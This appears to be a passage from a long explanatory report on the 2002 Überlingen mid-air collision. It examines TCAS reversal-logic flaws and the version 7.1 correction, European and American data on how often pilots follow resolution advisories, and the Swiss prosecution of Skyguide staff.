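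ICAO still bears some responsibility, because it already knew without Japan's warning that the RA should come first. Its training guidance gave the RA priority, but its procedures for pilots did not. The commission found the same omission in Japan's own official circular, so national authorities had also failed to pass the warning on. It is therefore fairer to call the problem a known gap than an unforeseeable clash.

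### Whether a clearer rule could have arrived in time

ICAO worked too slowly for a binding rule to be likely before Überlingen. Its Annex 6 amendment applied from 27 November 2003, 514 days after the collision, and the precedence rule took effect the same year. If ICAO had started on the day of the Japanese near miss and taken just as long, it would have finished on 29 June 2002, two days before Überlingen. If it had started when the interim report came out, it would have finished in November 2002. A near miss would probably also have created less urgency than a crash that killed 71 people.

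A letter would have been much quicker. ICAO sent its warning to member states 60 days after Überlingen. If it had sent a similar letter 60 days after the interim report, in August 2001, the warning would have had more than ten months to reach the crew through the Russian authorities and Bashkirian Airlines. Japan Airlines, which knew about the case from the start, took less than eight months to issue its own order.

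The Tupolev's pilots would have needed a bulletin or a revised manual to learn of the Japanese near miss, because they had already completed their TCAS training. According to the BFU, the captain passed his test in November 2000 and the instructor in December, both before the near miss. Some of the manual's TCAS pages date from March 2001, so it was still open to revision. But Russia had not fully carried out the training in ICAO's 1997 letter, so a second letter might have been no more effective.

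A general reminder to follow RAs might not have been enough, even if it had reached the crew. The Tupolev's manual already prohibited manoeuvres against an RA, and the Japanese captain's manual told him to comply at once. A useful bulletin would have described what happened over Suruga Bay and explained that a controller's order to descend does not cancel an RA to climb, because the other aircraft may already be descending on its own RA.

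## Does the system still work when one crew disobeys it?

Some crews will not follow an RA, however clear the rule and however good the training. The precedence rule is easier to defend if TCAS can recover when that happens, because the safety of a crew who comply then depends less on the other crew. TCAS can try to recover by reversing its advice. Over Lake Constance, it would then have instructed the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, which the Tupolev was already doing.

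Both aircraft had TCAS II version 7.0, which could issue reversals. The previous version, 6.04a, could not when both aircraft had TCAS, and the designers added the function partly for cases where one pilot does not follow the RA. Yet the two aircraft descended together for about 35 seconds, and neither crew received a reversal. Engineers working for EUROCONTROL had found the reason more than two years earlier.

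### How TCAS chose the directions

Before it issues an RA, each TCAS computer compares the vertical distance that a standard climb and a standard descent by its own aircraft would leave between the two aircraft at their closest point. It assumes that the other aircraft will continue along its present path.

Over Lake Constance, the result depended on how much lower the Boeing was than the Tupolev, which the BFU put at 25 or 50 feet. With 36 seconds left, a standard manoeuvre would move an aircraft about 735 feet up or down. The two approximate calculations below assume that the Tupolev was 50 feet higher.

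| Computer | Distance if its own aircraft climbs | Distance if its own aircraft descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev's | 785 feet | 685 feet |
| Boeing's | 685 feet | 785 feet |

In this case, each computer would have reached a compatible answer without consulting the other, but two computers with slightly different measurements could both prefer a climb. They therefore exchange their choices by data link, and a fixed priority settles any disagreement. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a EUROCONTROL study of the reversal logic, explains that the priority depends on the Mode S address, a code that identifies each aircraft's transponder. The aircraft with the lower address is the "master" and controls the choice of directions, and the other aircraft takes the opposite direction.

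The BFU gives the hexadecimal addresses as 154F38 for the Tupolev and 894012 for the Boeing, so the Tupolev was the master. This probably did not affect the original RAs, but it mattered afterwards because only the master could start a reversal in version 7.0.

The computers do not have to coordinate an instruction to climb or descend faster, because it does not change either aircraft's direction. The Boeing's crew received theirs at 21:35:10 and the Tupolev's at 21:35:24. The BFU attributes the 14-second gap to each computer working from an extrapolated path instead of the path it has measured.

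TCAS's instruction to the Boeing to descend faster made matters worse. The Tupolev had started down earlier and more steeply, and by 21:35:10 it was slightly below the Boeing. When the Boeing's crew followed the instruction, they reduced the small vertical gap between the planes.

### Why no reversal came

The BFU lists four conditions that version 7.0 had to meet before it could reverse an RA.

| Condition | Over Lake Constance |
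|---|---|
| The predicted distance at the closest point is greater in the new direction than in the original one, and more than 100 feet | Hard to meet, because the Tupolev's computer still assumed that its crew would climb |
| The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction | Not met |
| At least nine seconds have passed since the first RA | Met from 21:35:05 |
| At least four seconds remain before the calculated collision | Met until 21:35:28 |

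The timing conditions therefore left TCAS 23 seconds to issue a reversal. But a reversal would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, so the Tupolev first had to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing. From 21:35:04 until the collision, the Tupolev's computer recorded the two aircraft either on the same 128-foot step or with the Tupolev one step lower. Those steps are too coarse to prove that the gap never reached 100 feet. The BFU, which had better altitude data for the Boeing, puts the gap at less than 100 feet at 21:35:24 and concludes that the aircraft never met the conditions for a reversal.

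The BFU says the designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews lose trust in TCAS. A badly timed reversal can also cause the near collision it is meant to prevent. Chabert gives a simulated example in which a crew climb too high and start to level off just below another aircraft. TCAS instructs them to keep climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, then reverses the instruction just as they begin to comply. The aircraft pass less than 100 feet apart, although both crews follow every TCAS instruction. Without the reversal, they would have passed more than 400 feet apart.

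The 100-foot condition nevertheless ruled out a reversal in the most dangerous case, when two aircraft are climbing or descending side by side at the same height. Chabert identifies two further weaknesses, and both applied to this collision. Version 7.0 calculated as if its own crew were following the RA, even when its measurements showed them doing the opposite, so it overestimated how effective the original RA was. Also, only the master computer could start a reversal, and in this collision the master was the Tupolev's, which was wrongly treating its crew as compliant. The Boeing's computer could not start one, although its crew were complying.

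Chabert concludes that TCAS "operated according to its specification" but that the reversal logic did not achieve its purpose. This qualifies the BFU's finding that the equipment had not malfunctioned, because the specification itself was inadequate. The difference between a malfunction and an inadequate specification mattered in the later claims against the manufacturers.

### A flaw identified in 2000

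The engineers who found the flaw worked on EMOTION-7, a EUROCONTROL project set up to maintain version 7.0 in European service. According to EUROCONTROL's *EMOTION-7 Final Report* (2003), the project ran from January 2000 to December 2002. By April 2000 the team had described the scenario that later occurred over Lake Constance, in which two aircraft converge at the same level, a controller gives one of them a very late instruction, and its crew manoeuvre against their RA.

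From about 600,000 flight hours of French radar recordings, the team estimated that an encounter in French airspace would call for a reversal once every two months. In October 2000, three months before the near miss over Suruga Bay, they proposed a correction, change proposal 112 (CP112).

A real case followed in July 2001 over Belgium, when a crew who had climbed through their cleared level received an RA to climb but descended instead, towards an aircraft that was following its own RA to descend. According to radar data, the aircraft passed 108 feet apart vertically. When the engineers replayed the encounter with version 7.0, the reversal came one second before the closest point, too late to help. The team found further cases over France in November 2001 and March 2002 and over Germany in February 2002. On 14 June 2002, 17 days before the Überlingen collision, Chabert completed a new estimate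 that an aircraft in Europe would encounter the problem about 4.7 times per million flight hours.

EUROCONTROL's specialists simulated the collision with CP112 installed. The BFU reports that TCAS would have issued a reversal, and that the aircraft would have passed at a sufficient vertical distance if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The Tupolev's crew could have kept descending, because TCAS would have told them to descend, as the controller had.

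This result depended partly on luck. CP112 allowed a computer to detect that its own crew were disobeying, but still let only the master, the computer in the aircraft with the lower address, start a reversal. It therefore worked only if the disobedient crew were in that aircraft, which Chabert expected in half of all cases. The Tupolev had the lower address. If the Boeing had had it, CP112 would probably not have prevented the collision.

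### How version 7.1 recognises a disobedient crew

An improved proposal, CP112E, became part of the next version of the software, 7.1. It removes the requirement for a 100-foot gap and adds two checks. The computer waits at least ten seconds after the first RA before using either check, to give the crew time to comply, and stops using them four seconds before the aircraft are closest.

1. **Are the two aircraft still on a collision course?** The computer checks whether both are climbing or both descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute, with less than 600 feet between them. It then predicts their vertical distance at the closest point, using the least favourable estimate of the other aircraft's vertical speed. If the result is below 120 feet in two out of three successive calculations, it considers a reversal.
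2. **Is its own crew disobeying?** If the collision-course check has not led to a reversal and both aircraft have TCAS, the computer compares its own vertical speed with the RA. A crew told to climb are disobeying if they are descending at more than 1,200 feet per minute. The computer then stops assuming that they will comply and projects their actual descent. If that would bring the aircraft within 120 feet of each other, and the other aircraft is also descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute, it reverses the RA.

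The collision-course check avoids the problem of the master because it works no matter which crew are disobeying. A master whose own crew are complying can still detect that the RA is failing and reverse it. The engineers had considered abolishing the master's priority, but thought this too big a change for software that had to work with older versions. Before reversing because of this check, the computer models both directions again to confirm that a reversal would help.

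The recorded flight data suggest roughly when version 7.1 might have acted. At 21:35:08, 12 seconds after the RAs and 24 seconds before the collision, the Tupolev was descending at about 1,420 feet per minute and the Boeing at about 1,220. Both rates exceeded the thresholds for detecting a disobedient crew.

The design of TCAS allows a crew 2.5 seconds to respond to a reversal, with a pull of about a third of g, which is firmer than for a first RA. If the reversal had come two seconds later, at 21:35:10, and the Boeing's crew had responded this way, the Boeing would have been about 300 feet higher when the paths crossed than when the reversal came. The Tupolev actually lost more than 800 feet over the same period, so the two aircraft would have passed more than 1,000 feet apart.

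Chabert's replay of the Belgian encounter tests this more directly. With CP112E, the reversal came 14 seconds before the closest point, and the vertical distance rose from 108 feet to 635. When the two addresses were exchanged, making the complying aircraft the master, the reversal came 12 seconds before the closest point and the vertical distance was 520 feet.

### How much difference it makes

Chabert also tested the change on two large sets of simulated encounters. ICAO's standard set tests the reversal logic severely but does not represent any real airspace. EUROCONTROL's set, built from French and British radar data, is more realistic. The percentages in the table are risk ratios, which compare the danger with and without TCAS. A near mid-air collision here means that the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

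| Encounter | ICAO set, 7.0 | ICAO set, with CP112E | European set, 7.0 | European set, with CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their RAs | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One crew do not follow theirs | 11.0% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 9.9% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 12.5% |

On the European figures, TCAS still removes more than 80 percent of the risk when one crew ignore it, with or without the CP112E correction. Disobedience multiplies the remaining risk by about eight under version 7.0, and still by about seven with the correction. The correction makes a large difference in encounters like Überlingen, but those are a small part of the encounters in which one crew fail to respond.

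The figures also support the argument that a crew who ignore their RA can leave other aircraft worse protected than if that crew had no TCAS. Under version 7.0, the risk in both the ICAO and European sets is higher when the other crew disregard their TCAS than when they have none. CP112E reverses that order in the ICAO set but not in the European one.

The CP112E correction makes little difference when one crew ignores its RA and the other responds slowly and weakly. Chabert repeated the tests with a slow pilot, who takes nine seconds to respond to the first RA and then climbs or descends at only 500 feet per minute. In the ICAO set, with the other crew ignoring their RA, the risk ratio was 38.4 percent under version 7.0 and 37.2 percent with CP112E.

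In the tests, the correction caused no new near collisions. On real European encounters, the share of RAs that TCAS strengthened or reversed rose from 3.4 to 3.6 percent in the worst case, so crews would hardly notice the increase. An aircraft with the new logic gained some protection even when the other still had version 7.0. When one crew disobeyed, the ICAO risk ratio fell from 11 to 9 percent with one aircraft upgraded, and to 7 percent with both.

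### "Level off"

Version 7.1 also corrected an instruction that crews often misunderstood. When an aircraft is climbing or descending towards another, the crew may only need to slow the climb or descent. Version 6.04a announced this as "reduce climb" or "reduce descent", but some pilots took the message to mean "climb" or "descend" and increased their vertical speed. Version 7.0 changed the words to "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not specify whether to increase or reduce it, and crews continued to make the same mistake.

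Version 7.1 replaced that message with "level off, level off". The change affects far more flights than the reversal logic, because RAs to limit vertical speed made up about two thirds of all RAs observed in Europe. A crew who misunderstand such an RA may disobey TCAS while trying to follow it, and a precedence rule cannot prevent that.

*Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) estimates the risk from both flaws together at 2.7 collisions per 100 million flight hours, or one in Europe every three years. That is more than 25 times the tolerable rate for a catastrophic equipment hazard. The paper predicts one collision every 12 years if every aircraft has version 7.1.

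Those figures come from a model and do not isolate the reversal flaw. At one collision every three years, Europe would have had two or three between the start of its TCAS requirement in 2000 and the study in 2008. The study mentions only Überlingen. The shortfall is too small to refute the estimate, but it is a reason not to treat it as precise. The evidence that the flaw was recurring is firmer. Besides the near miss over Japan and the Überlingen collision, monitoring had found eight cases in Europe in five years. According to the study, only chance had prevented a collision in each of the eight.

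### Why the correction took so long

Engineers had a draft correction 20 months before the Überlingen collision, but European airlines did not have to complete the upgrade until more than 13 years after the crash.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2000 | Engineers propose CP112 |
| 1 July 2002 | Überlingen collision |
| May 2004 | Engineers complete a draft of CP112E |
| March 2008 | US and European standards committees agree on version 7.1 |
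| 1 March 2012 | EU requires version 7.1 on new aircraft |
| 1 January 2014 | ICAO requires it for new installations |
| 1 December 2015 | EU deadline for existing aircraft |
| 1 January 2017 | ICAO deadline for all aircraft that must carry TCAS II |

Part of the delay was technical. CP112 worked in only half of the relevant cases, and encounters supplied by the FAA showed that it could make some situations worse. While investigating the collision in the second half of 2002, the engineers also discovered that reversals could fail when the other aircraft had no TCAS or had it in TA-only mode, a problem CP112 did not address. They began the redesign in May 2003 and finished a year later.

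Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, then had to approve the new logic. As of Chabert's report of July 2004, the RTCA committee responsible for TCAS had not yet restarted. The committees also had to deal with the "adjust vertical speed" problem, which engineers had identified in 2003, according to EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010). The reference article *TCAS II version 7.1* states that RTCA approved the finished standard in June 2008 and EUROCAE in September.

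American researchers also tested the changes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) says that the original reversal logic was based on assumptions and engineering judgment that engineers had to reconsider after experience with the system in service.

Some caution was reasonable, since a faulty change would have affected thousands of aircraft and CP112 had turned out to need more work. The delay after 2008, when the standard was ready, is harder to justify. Chabert and Drévillon compared 15 timetables for introducing it. They found that fitting version 7.1 only to new aircraft would bring no benefit in the short term, and that upgrading existing aircraft would bring much less benefit if airlines left the work until just before a deadline. Only the fastest timetable would complete the change in Europe before the calculated risk implied another collision.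 They recommended introducing version 7.1 as rapidly as possible, but the European rule did not apply to existing aircraft until seven years after the standard was ready.

### What version 7.1 still cannot resolve

The main remaining danger is that a disobeying crew will change their minds. TCAS cannot predict whether a crew will keep disobeying, so it may reverse the RA just as they decide to follow the original one. Over Lake Constance, the captain briefly eased the Tupolev's descent, and the copilot was arguing for a climb. If the crew had given in to him at about 21:35:10, version 7.1 might have ordered them to descend as they began to climb, while ordering the Boeing to climb. Both aircraft could then have climbed. Chabert and Drévillon describe a limit of one reversal per encounter as a design principle of version 7.0, and neither of the two changes in version 7.1 was meant to lift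 it.

A crew who start manoeuvring against their RA at the last moment may also leave no time for a reversal. Even if one comes in time, the complying crew must switch from a descent to a climb and trust an instruction that contradicts the one they have just followed. Their response is essential because the disobedient crew may ignore the reversal too. The precedence rule therefore has to cover every RA in an encounter, including one that contradicts the previous one.

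The risk also depends on how precisely aircraft report their altitude. Some transponders report it in steps of 100 feet instead of 25, so TCAS estimates the other aircraft's rate of climb or descent less accurately. The engineers made reversals harder to trigger in such cases, to avoid unnecessary ones. In the ICAO set, with one crew disobeying, the risk ratio with CP112E was 8.5 percent for aircraft reporting in 100-foot steps and 7.0 percent for those reporting in 25-foot steps.

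Chabert's simulated encounters also involved only two aircraft at a time. They show that TCAS can often recover when one of the two crews disobeys, but they do not test Ladkin's objection about a third aircraft. A reversal that sends a complying crew away from one aircraft could send them towards another, with less time left to avoid it.

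## Do crews follow advisories now?

TCAS version 7.1 can recover from some disobedience, but its protection still depends heavily on how crews respond. A crew can fail to follow an RA by not responding, responding too weakly or too late, overdoing the manoeuvre, or flying in the opposite direction. Published estimates of how often this happens range from 1 percent to more than 80 percent of RAs, largely because researchers have counted different things.

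### Early estimates

The lowest figures come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. It searched incident databases for key words and found that crews had not followed about 4 percent of RAs worldwide and 1 percent in Europe. Such a search can find only the failures that somebody recorded, and EUROCONTROL's safety study *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) points out that nobody had analysed the individual events.

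In 2011 data from European en-route airspace, crews failed to follow about 35 percent of advisories correctly. They flew the wrong vertical speed in 21 percent of cases, did not react in 11 percent and went the opposite way in 3 percent.

The American figures are worse. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study in which 64 percent of pilots moved in the right direction but less promptly or firmly than TCAS required, and 23 percent moved in the opposite direction. The other 13 percent responded as the designers had assumed. Some of those who moved the opposite way may have been avoiding the other aircraft by eye. EUROCONTROL also notes that American resolution advisories are more common on approach and involve a different mix of traffic.

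EUROCONTROL also surveyed pilots online and received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. About 36 percent had experienced an RA in the previous five years, and 15 percent of those, or roughly 200 pilots, said they had not followed one. EUROCONTROL estimates that crews do not follow about 11 percent of RAs. Pilots usually know if they decided to ignore an RA but may not realise they responded too weakly, so a survey mainly measures deliberate refusals.

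### Nine million flight hours of radar data

The most detailed measurement of compliance is in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). The two EUROCONTROL researchers collected the RA messages that aircraft sent to ground radar over 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. They analysed 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, and could assess the pilots' response to just over 1,000 of them.

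Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) published their first results in *What's going on up there?* and reported that crews had followed only 38 percent of RAs and had flown opposite to 34 percent. After comments on the study, they added a second way of scoring the same data. The table compares the two methods eight seconds after the RA.

| Response | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
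| Too weak or late | 24%, including no response | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the one the RA requires, and ignores what the aircraft was doing beforehand. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to level off. They begin after the permitted five seconds and apply a quarter of g, which reduces the climb by 483 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the RA, the vertical speed is:

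2,100 − (3 × 483) = about 650 feet per minute

Because the aircraft is still climbing, Method A scores the response as "opposite", although the crew have done what the designers expected. Method B allows for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration, and scores the same response as "followed". The choice of method matters a great deal because about two thirds of the RAs were instructions to level off.

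Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A probably counts too many opposite responses, but want to confirm this with recordings from aircraft. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, repeated the older figure and called the trend "alarming". ICAO cites a EUROCONTROL figure of 40 to 50 percent of RAs flown incorrectly, which is closer to Method B's result.

Method B can undercount crews who fly the wrong way. It scores a response as opposite only if the crew change their vertical speed against the RA by more than 300 feet per minute, so a crew who are already descending when TCAS tells them to climb, and continue as before, count as not responding. In the published data, 40 crews made no measurable change while already moving the wrong way, and another 10 changed their vertical speed against the RA. Together they make up about 5 percent of the responses,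 which is probably a better estimate of wrong-way flying than either 1 or 34 percent.

By Method B's criteria, the Tupolev's response over Lake Constance was opposite, because it was descending at about 1,420 feet per minute twelve seconds after the RA to climb. The Boeing only just passed, descending at about 1,220 feet per minute when the method requires more than 1,200.

### Crews do worst from level flight

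Crews followed about two thirds of level-off RAs but less than a third of RAs to climb or descend. The table combines the climb and descend RAs and groups them by what the aircraft was doing when the RA sounded. It uses Method B at eight seconds.

| Aircraft's movement at the RA | Number | Followed | Weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the direction of the RA | 151 | 58 | 49 | 30 | 5 | 9 |
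| Level | 38 | 2 | 11 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Against the RA | 81 | 25 | 44 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The aircraft over Lake Constance were both level when their RAs sounded. In the radar study, only two of the 38 crews in that position followed the RA fully, and 24 did not measurably respond. The sample is small, and the study did not investigate the crews' reasons. The radar may register an RA up to three seconds late, but this cannot explain the result because it means crews had more time to respond than the recorded times indicate.

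Extra time did not help much either. Almost four out of five crews whose climb or descend RA was still active after 12 seconds were in the same response category as at eight seconds. This included most of the crews that had responded weakly or not at all.

Crews also often responded badly when a second RA strengthened or reversed the first. By Method A, the only method the researchers applied to these second RAs, crews responded too weakly or in the opposite direction to 18 of 29. Only five of the 29 were reversals, too few to show whether crews respond to reversals well enough for the improved reversal logic in version 7.1 to work.

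Under Method B, airline crews followed 59 percent of RAs, cargo crews 51 percent, and business aircraft crews 40 percent. The study found no significant difference between aircraft registered in EASA countries and those registered elsewhere.

Some crews could not have received an RA. In two weeks of data on about 122,000 airline flights, 696 flew for at least five minutes above FL 100 in TA-only mode, most of them probably because the crew had selected it by mistake. On another 1,715, TCAS was switched off, out of service or not installed. Other aircraft could not coordinate an RA with any of these flights, which made up about 2 percent of the total.

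In the same data, which cover more than a thousand encounters, the researchers found no RA involving more than one threat. This does not refute Ladkin's objection about a third aircraft, but it suggests that such encounters are very rare in Europe.

### Why crews deviate

Pilots most often blame visual contact with the other aircraft for not following an RA. In EUROCONTROL's survey, it accounted for more than 70 percent of the RAs that crews had declined without a valid reason. But it cannot fully explain the radar data. Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor responses at high altitude, where crews are less likely to see the other aircraft and are generally expected to ignore fewer RAs. Under Method A, crews followed only 4 of 28 climb RAs above FL 290. The survey and the radar data may measure different failures, since one pilot may see the traffic and deliberately refuse the RA while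 another tries to follow it but responds too gently.

Needless alerts also weaken compliance. TCAS often issues a level-off RA when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards a level 1,000 feet above or below another aircraft, even though the controller has separated the two correctly and the crew already intend to stop at their assigned level. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots who receive this RA delay levelling off until they reach the assigned level. Each time a crew do this without harm, they have a little more reason to do the same at the next RA.

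RAs are also rare enough to surprise a crew. The first analysis of the radar data found one every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years. But surprise does not seem to explain refusals very well, because pilots in the survey were no more likely to follow an RA if a TA had warned them first.

The conflict that caused the Überlingen collision has also recurred. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study describes seven real events, and in three of them the crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the RA. One crew increased their descent against the RA because the controller had told them to and they could see the traffic. Another reversed the manoeuvre TCAS had given them, and a third ignored several later RAs and kept following the controller. In a fourth event, the crew did not follow an RA to descend because the other aircraft was climbing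 below them and they thought descending would increase the danger. EUROCONTROL chose these events as illustrations, so they do not show how often each kind occurs.

In the simulator experiments in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68 percent of runs. On average, they were in compliance for 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. An automatic response produced full compliance more often, but it greatly reduced the time in compliance when the advisory required a climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

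Those averages do not show how pilots respond when a controller contradicts the RA. EUROCONTROL's RADE-2A simulation produced clearances that contradicted RAs, but it tested controllers, not pilots. The experiments are therefore better evidence that pilots can learn to fly an RA than that they will follow one over a controller's urgent order.

### What non-compliance costs

In Chabert's simulations of European traffic with the corrected reversal logic, the risk ratio (the risk with TCAS divided by the risk without it) was 2.3 percent when both crews followed their RAs and 16.8 percent when one did not. If both crews ignore their RAs, TCAS has no effect and the ratio is 100 percent. These figures allow a rough estimate of how different rates of non-compliance would affect the risk, assuming each crew decides independently.

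If 10 percent of crews do not respond or go the opposite way, as in Method B's overall result, both crews comply in 81 percent of encounters, one complies in 18 percent and neither does in 1 percent:

(81% × 2.3%) + (18% × 16.8%) + (1% × 100%) = 5.9%

The remaining risk is about two and a half times what it would be with full compliance. For climb and descend RAs, where about 27 percent of crews did not respond or went the opposite way, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 15 percent. TCAS would still remove most of the danger, but the remaining risk would be more than six times as high as with full compliance.

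This calculation is too optimistic because it counts weak responses as correct. However, it may be too pessimistic because crews may be more likely to ignore unnecessary RAs. It also applies only when both aircraft receive an RA, which happened in just 16 percent of the encounters in the radar study. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, warn that simulations can underestimate collision risk if they assume that pilots respond the same way in every encounter. The poor responses from level flight suggest that this assumption is wrong.

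Michalski and Drozdowski's close encounters, in which the aircraft passed within 1 NM horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, show the same pattern. For climb and descend RAs, the average vertical distance was about 460 feet when the crew followed the RA, 340 when they responded weakly, 280 when they did not respond and 100 when they went the opposite way. The first group had only seven encounters and the last only two.

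Crews also failed to follow an RA in some of the most serious incidents. EUROCONTROL examined 90 significant losses of separation in European en-route airspace. In two of the seven most severe, a crew did not fly the profile TCAS commanded, and only luck prevented a collision.

### Another Tupolev under Zurich's control

On 14 February 2005, a Tupolev 154 and an Airbus A319 came too close in German airspace that Zurich controlled. The incident resembled Überlingen in aircraft types and location, but neither crew received an RA, according to the Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report No. 1926*.

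Both aircraft were approaching Zurich. The controller had cleared the Airbus to FL 130 and the Tupolev to FL 150, but the Tupolev's crew thought they were cleared to FL 110 and kept descending. When the STCA warned the controller, the Tupolev had already passed FL 138. Four seconds later he told its crew to stop descending and where the Airbus was. The Tupolev descended to FL 133, then climbed back to FL 140 on his instruction. The controller had to keep the aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 NM horizontally, but at one point they were only 300 feet and 1.5 NM apart.

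Both crews received a TA and saw the other aircraft. The Airbus's crew continued normally, as they should after a TA alone. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instructions to stop and climb, and no RA contradicted them. TCAS would have issued an RA only if it had predicted that the aircraft would be within 0.8 NM of each other when they reached the same altitude, and the Tupolev's turn was already increasing the distance between them.

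The Swiss investigators attributed the incident to the Tupolev's crew descending below their cleared level for unknown reasons, and suspected poor crew resource management. The incident does not show whether crews had learned to follow an RA over a controller's instruction. It is better evidence for the value of the STCA, which had been partly unavailable in 2002 and this time prompted the controller to act.

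A more recent encounter looks closer to how TCAS is meant to work. On 10 July 2026, an Iberia A321XLR and an Air Europa Boeing 787 were flying towards each other at FL 360 near the Canary Islands when TCAS alerted both crews. *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026) reports that the Airbus descended 500 feet and the Boeing climbed 400, but does not mention what instructions the controllers gave. The climb and descent are consistent with coordinated RAs, though Spain's accident investigators have only opened an inquiry.

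### Whether the rule changed behaviour

None of these studies compares the same airspace before and after the precedence rule took effect in 2003. The share of opposite responses in Europe appears to fall from 3 percent in the 2011 data to 1 percent by Method B, but the definitions may differ. Even if the fall is real, better training or the clearer "level off" instruction in version 7.1 could have caused it.

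The newest sources do not show how often crews follow RAs. IATA's *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025* says IATA has added Method B to its flight-data sharing system, working with EUROCONTROL, British Airways, Cathay Pacific and Japan Airlines. Participating airlines can now compare their crews' responses using flight data instead of radar, but the report's section on mid-air collisions gives no compliance rate. FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025) reports that RAs have been more frequent in Switzerland since 2022, but their frequency does not show how crews respond to them.

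A more basic problem is that the studies count all RAs, while the precedence rule matters only when a controller has given a conflicting instruction. The pilot survey provides an indirect clue. If crews fail to follow about 11 percent of RAs, and visual contact explains more than 70 percent of the unjustified refusals, then unjustified refusals for all other reasons, including controllers' orders, occur in at most about 3 percent of RAs. That would be reassuring if controllers often contradicted RAs, but if they rarely do, crews could still be following the controller in a large share of those cases. To find out, researchers would have to match RA messages with recordings of what controllers were telling crews at the time.

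## Who was held responsible

The BFU could not assign blame, so the courts did. A Swiss court convicted three managers and a maintenance project leader at Skyguide, none of whom had spoken to either crew that night. A German court held Germany liable for Skyguide's actions, and Spanish courts held the companies behind the TCAS units liable. The rulings are compatible because criminal guilt, a state's duty to compensate and a manufacturer's liability for its product depend on different tests.

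### The killing of Peter Nielsen

The controller was Peter Nielsen, who was born in Denmark. On 24 February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect whose wife and two children had died in the Tupolev, stabbed him to death at Nielsen's home near Zurich. The BFU had not yet published its report, and nobody had charged Nielsen with an offence.

In October 2005 a Zurich court found Kaloyev guilty of intentional killing and sentenced him to eight years in prison, according to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (2007). The courts later reduced the sentence because of diminished responsibility, and he left prison in November 2007.

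### The trial at Bülach

In August 2006 prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter and negligent disruption of public transport. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), an article on an aviation-safety reference site, lists them:

- three air traffic control managers
- the leader of the maintenance project and another member of the technical staff
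- a supervisor
- a technical system manager
- the second controller, who had been resting when the aircraft collided

All eight denied responsibility. The prosecutors wanted suspended sentences of between six and 15 months, Swissinfo's *Charges brought against Skyguide staff* (2006) reported.

Skyguide was not a defendant. The company told FlightGlobal that the charges were against private individuals and that it was not legally involved. Prosecutors also did not charge the head of Skyguide at the time of the collision, on the grounds that he had not known how the organisation was working in practice and had no "direct responsibility". That reason is uncomfortable because the BFU had criticised Skyguide's management for tolerating the night-shift arrangement for years, and he might have been easier to prosecute if he had asked more questions.

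The trial opened in May 2007 at the district court in Bülach, near Zurich. Several of the accused blamed Nielsen, according to Swissinfo's *Skyguide trial hears testimonies*. Nielsen was dead by then, but he had given the BFU a full account. The prosecution replied that the fault was not his alone. It argued that a "chain reaction of breaches of duty and casual neglect" had caused the disaster and that managers had tolerated breaches of international safety rules, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*.

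On 4 September 2007 the court convicted the three managers and the project leader. Each manager received a suspended one-year sentence. Most reports say the project leader was fined 13,500 francs, and SKYbrary describes the fine as suspended. The German broadcaster DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) adds 90 days in jail, and The Irish Times puts the fine at 150 francs. All these reports probably describe the same fine, because Swiss courts set fines as a number of daily units, and 90 units of 150 francs make 13,500.

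The court's reasoning on the managers was close to the BFU's. The court found that two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision. The presiding judge, Rainer Hohler, said that leaving one controller in charge of the whole centre at night went "completely against air traffic security principles". The managers also knew that the maintenance work would make the controller's job harder. The Independent reported that, in the court's view, the convicted men had contributed to a "climate of negligence" at Skyguide.

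The court acquitted the other four, including the resting controller, partly because working alone in light traffic had been common practice. The prosecution had also failed to prove that Nielsen lacked the information he needed.

The practice therefore helped to acquit the controller who had used it and to convict the managers who had allowed it. This is defensible, because a controller who takes the break his colleagues take has little power to change the roster, while a manager's job includes deciding whether the roster is safe.

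The project leader's conviction is harder to assess because so many people were involved in the failures in preparing the maintenance work. But Hohler said that none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that somebody else might have prevented the disaster.

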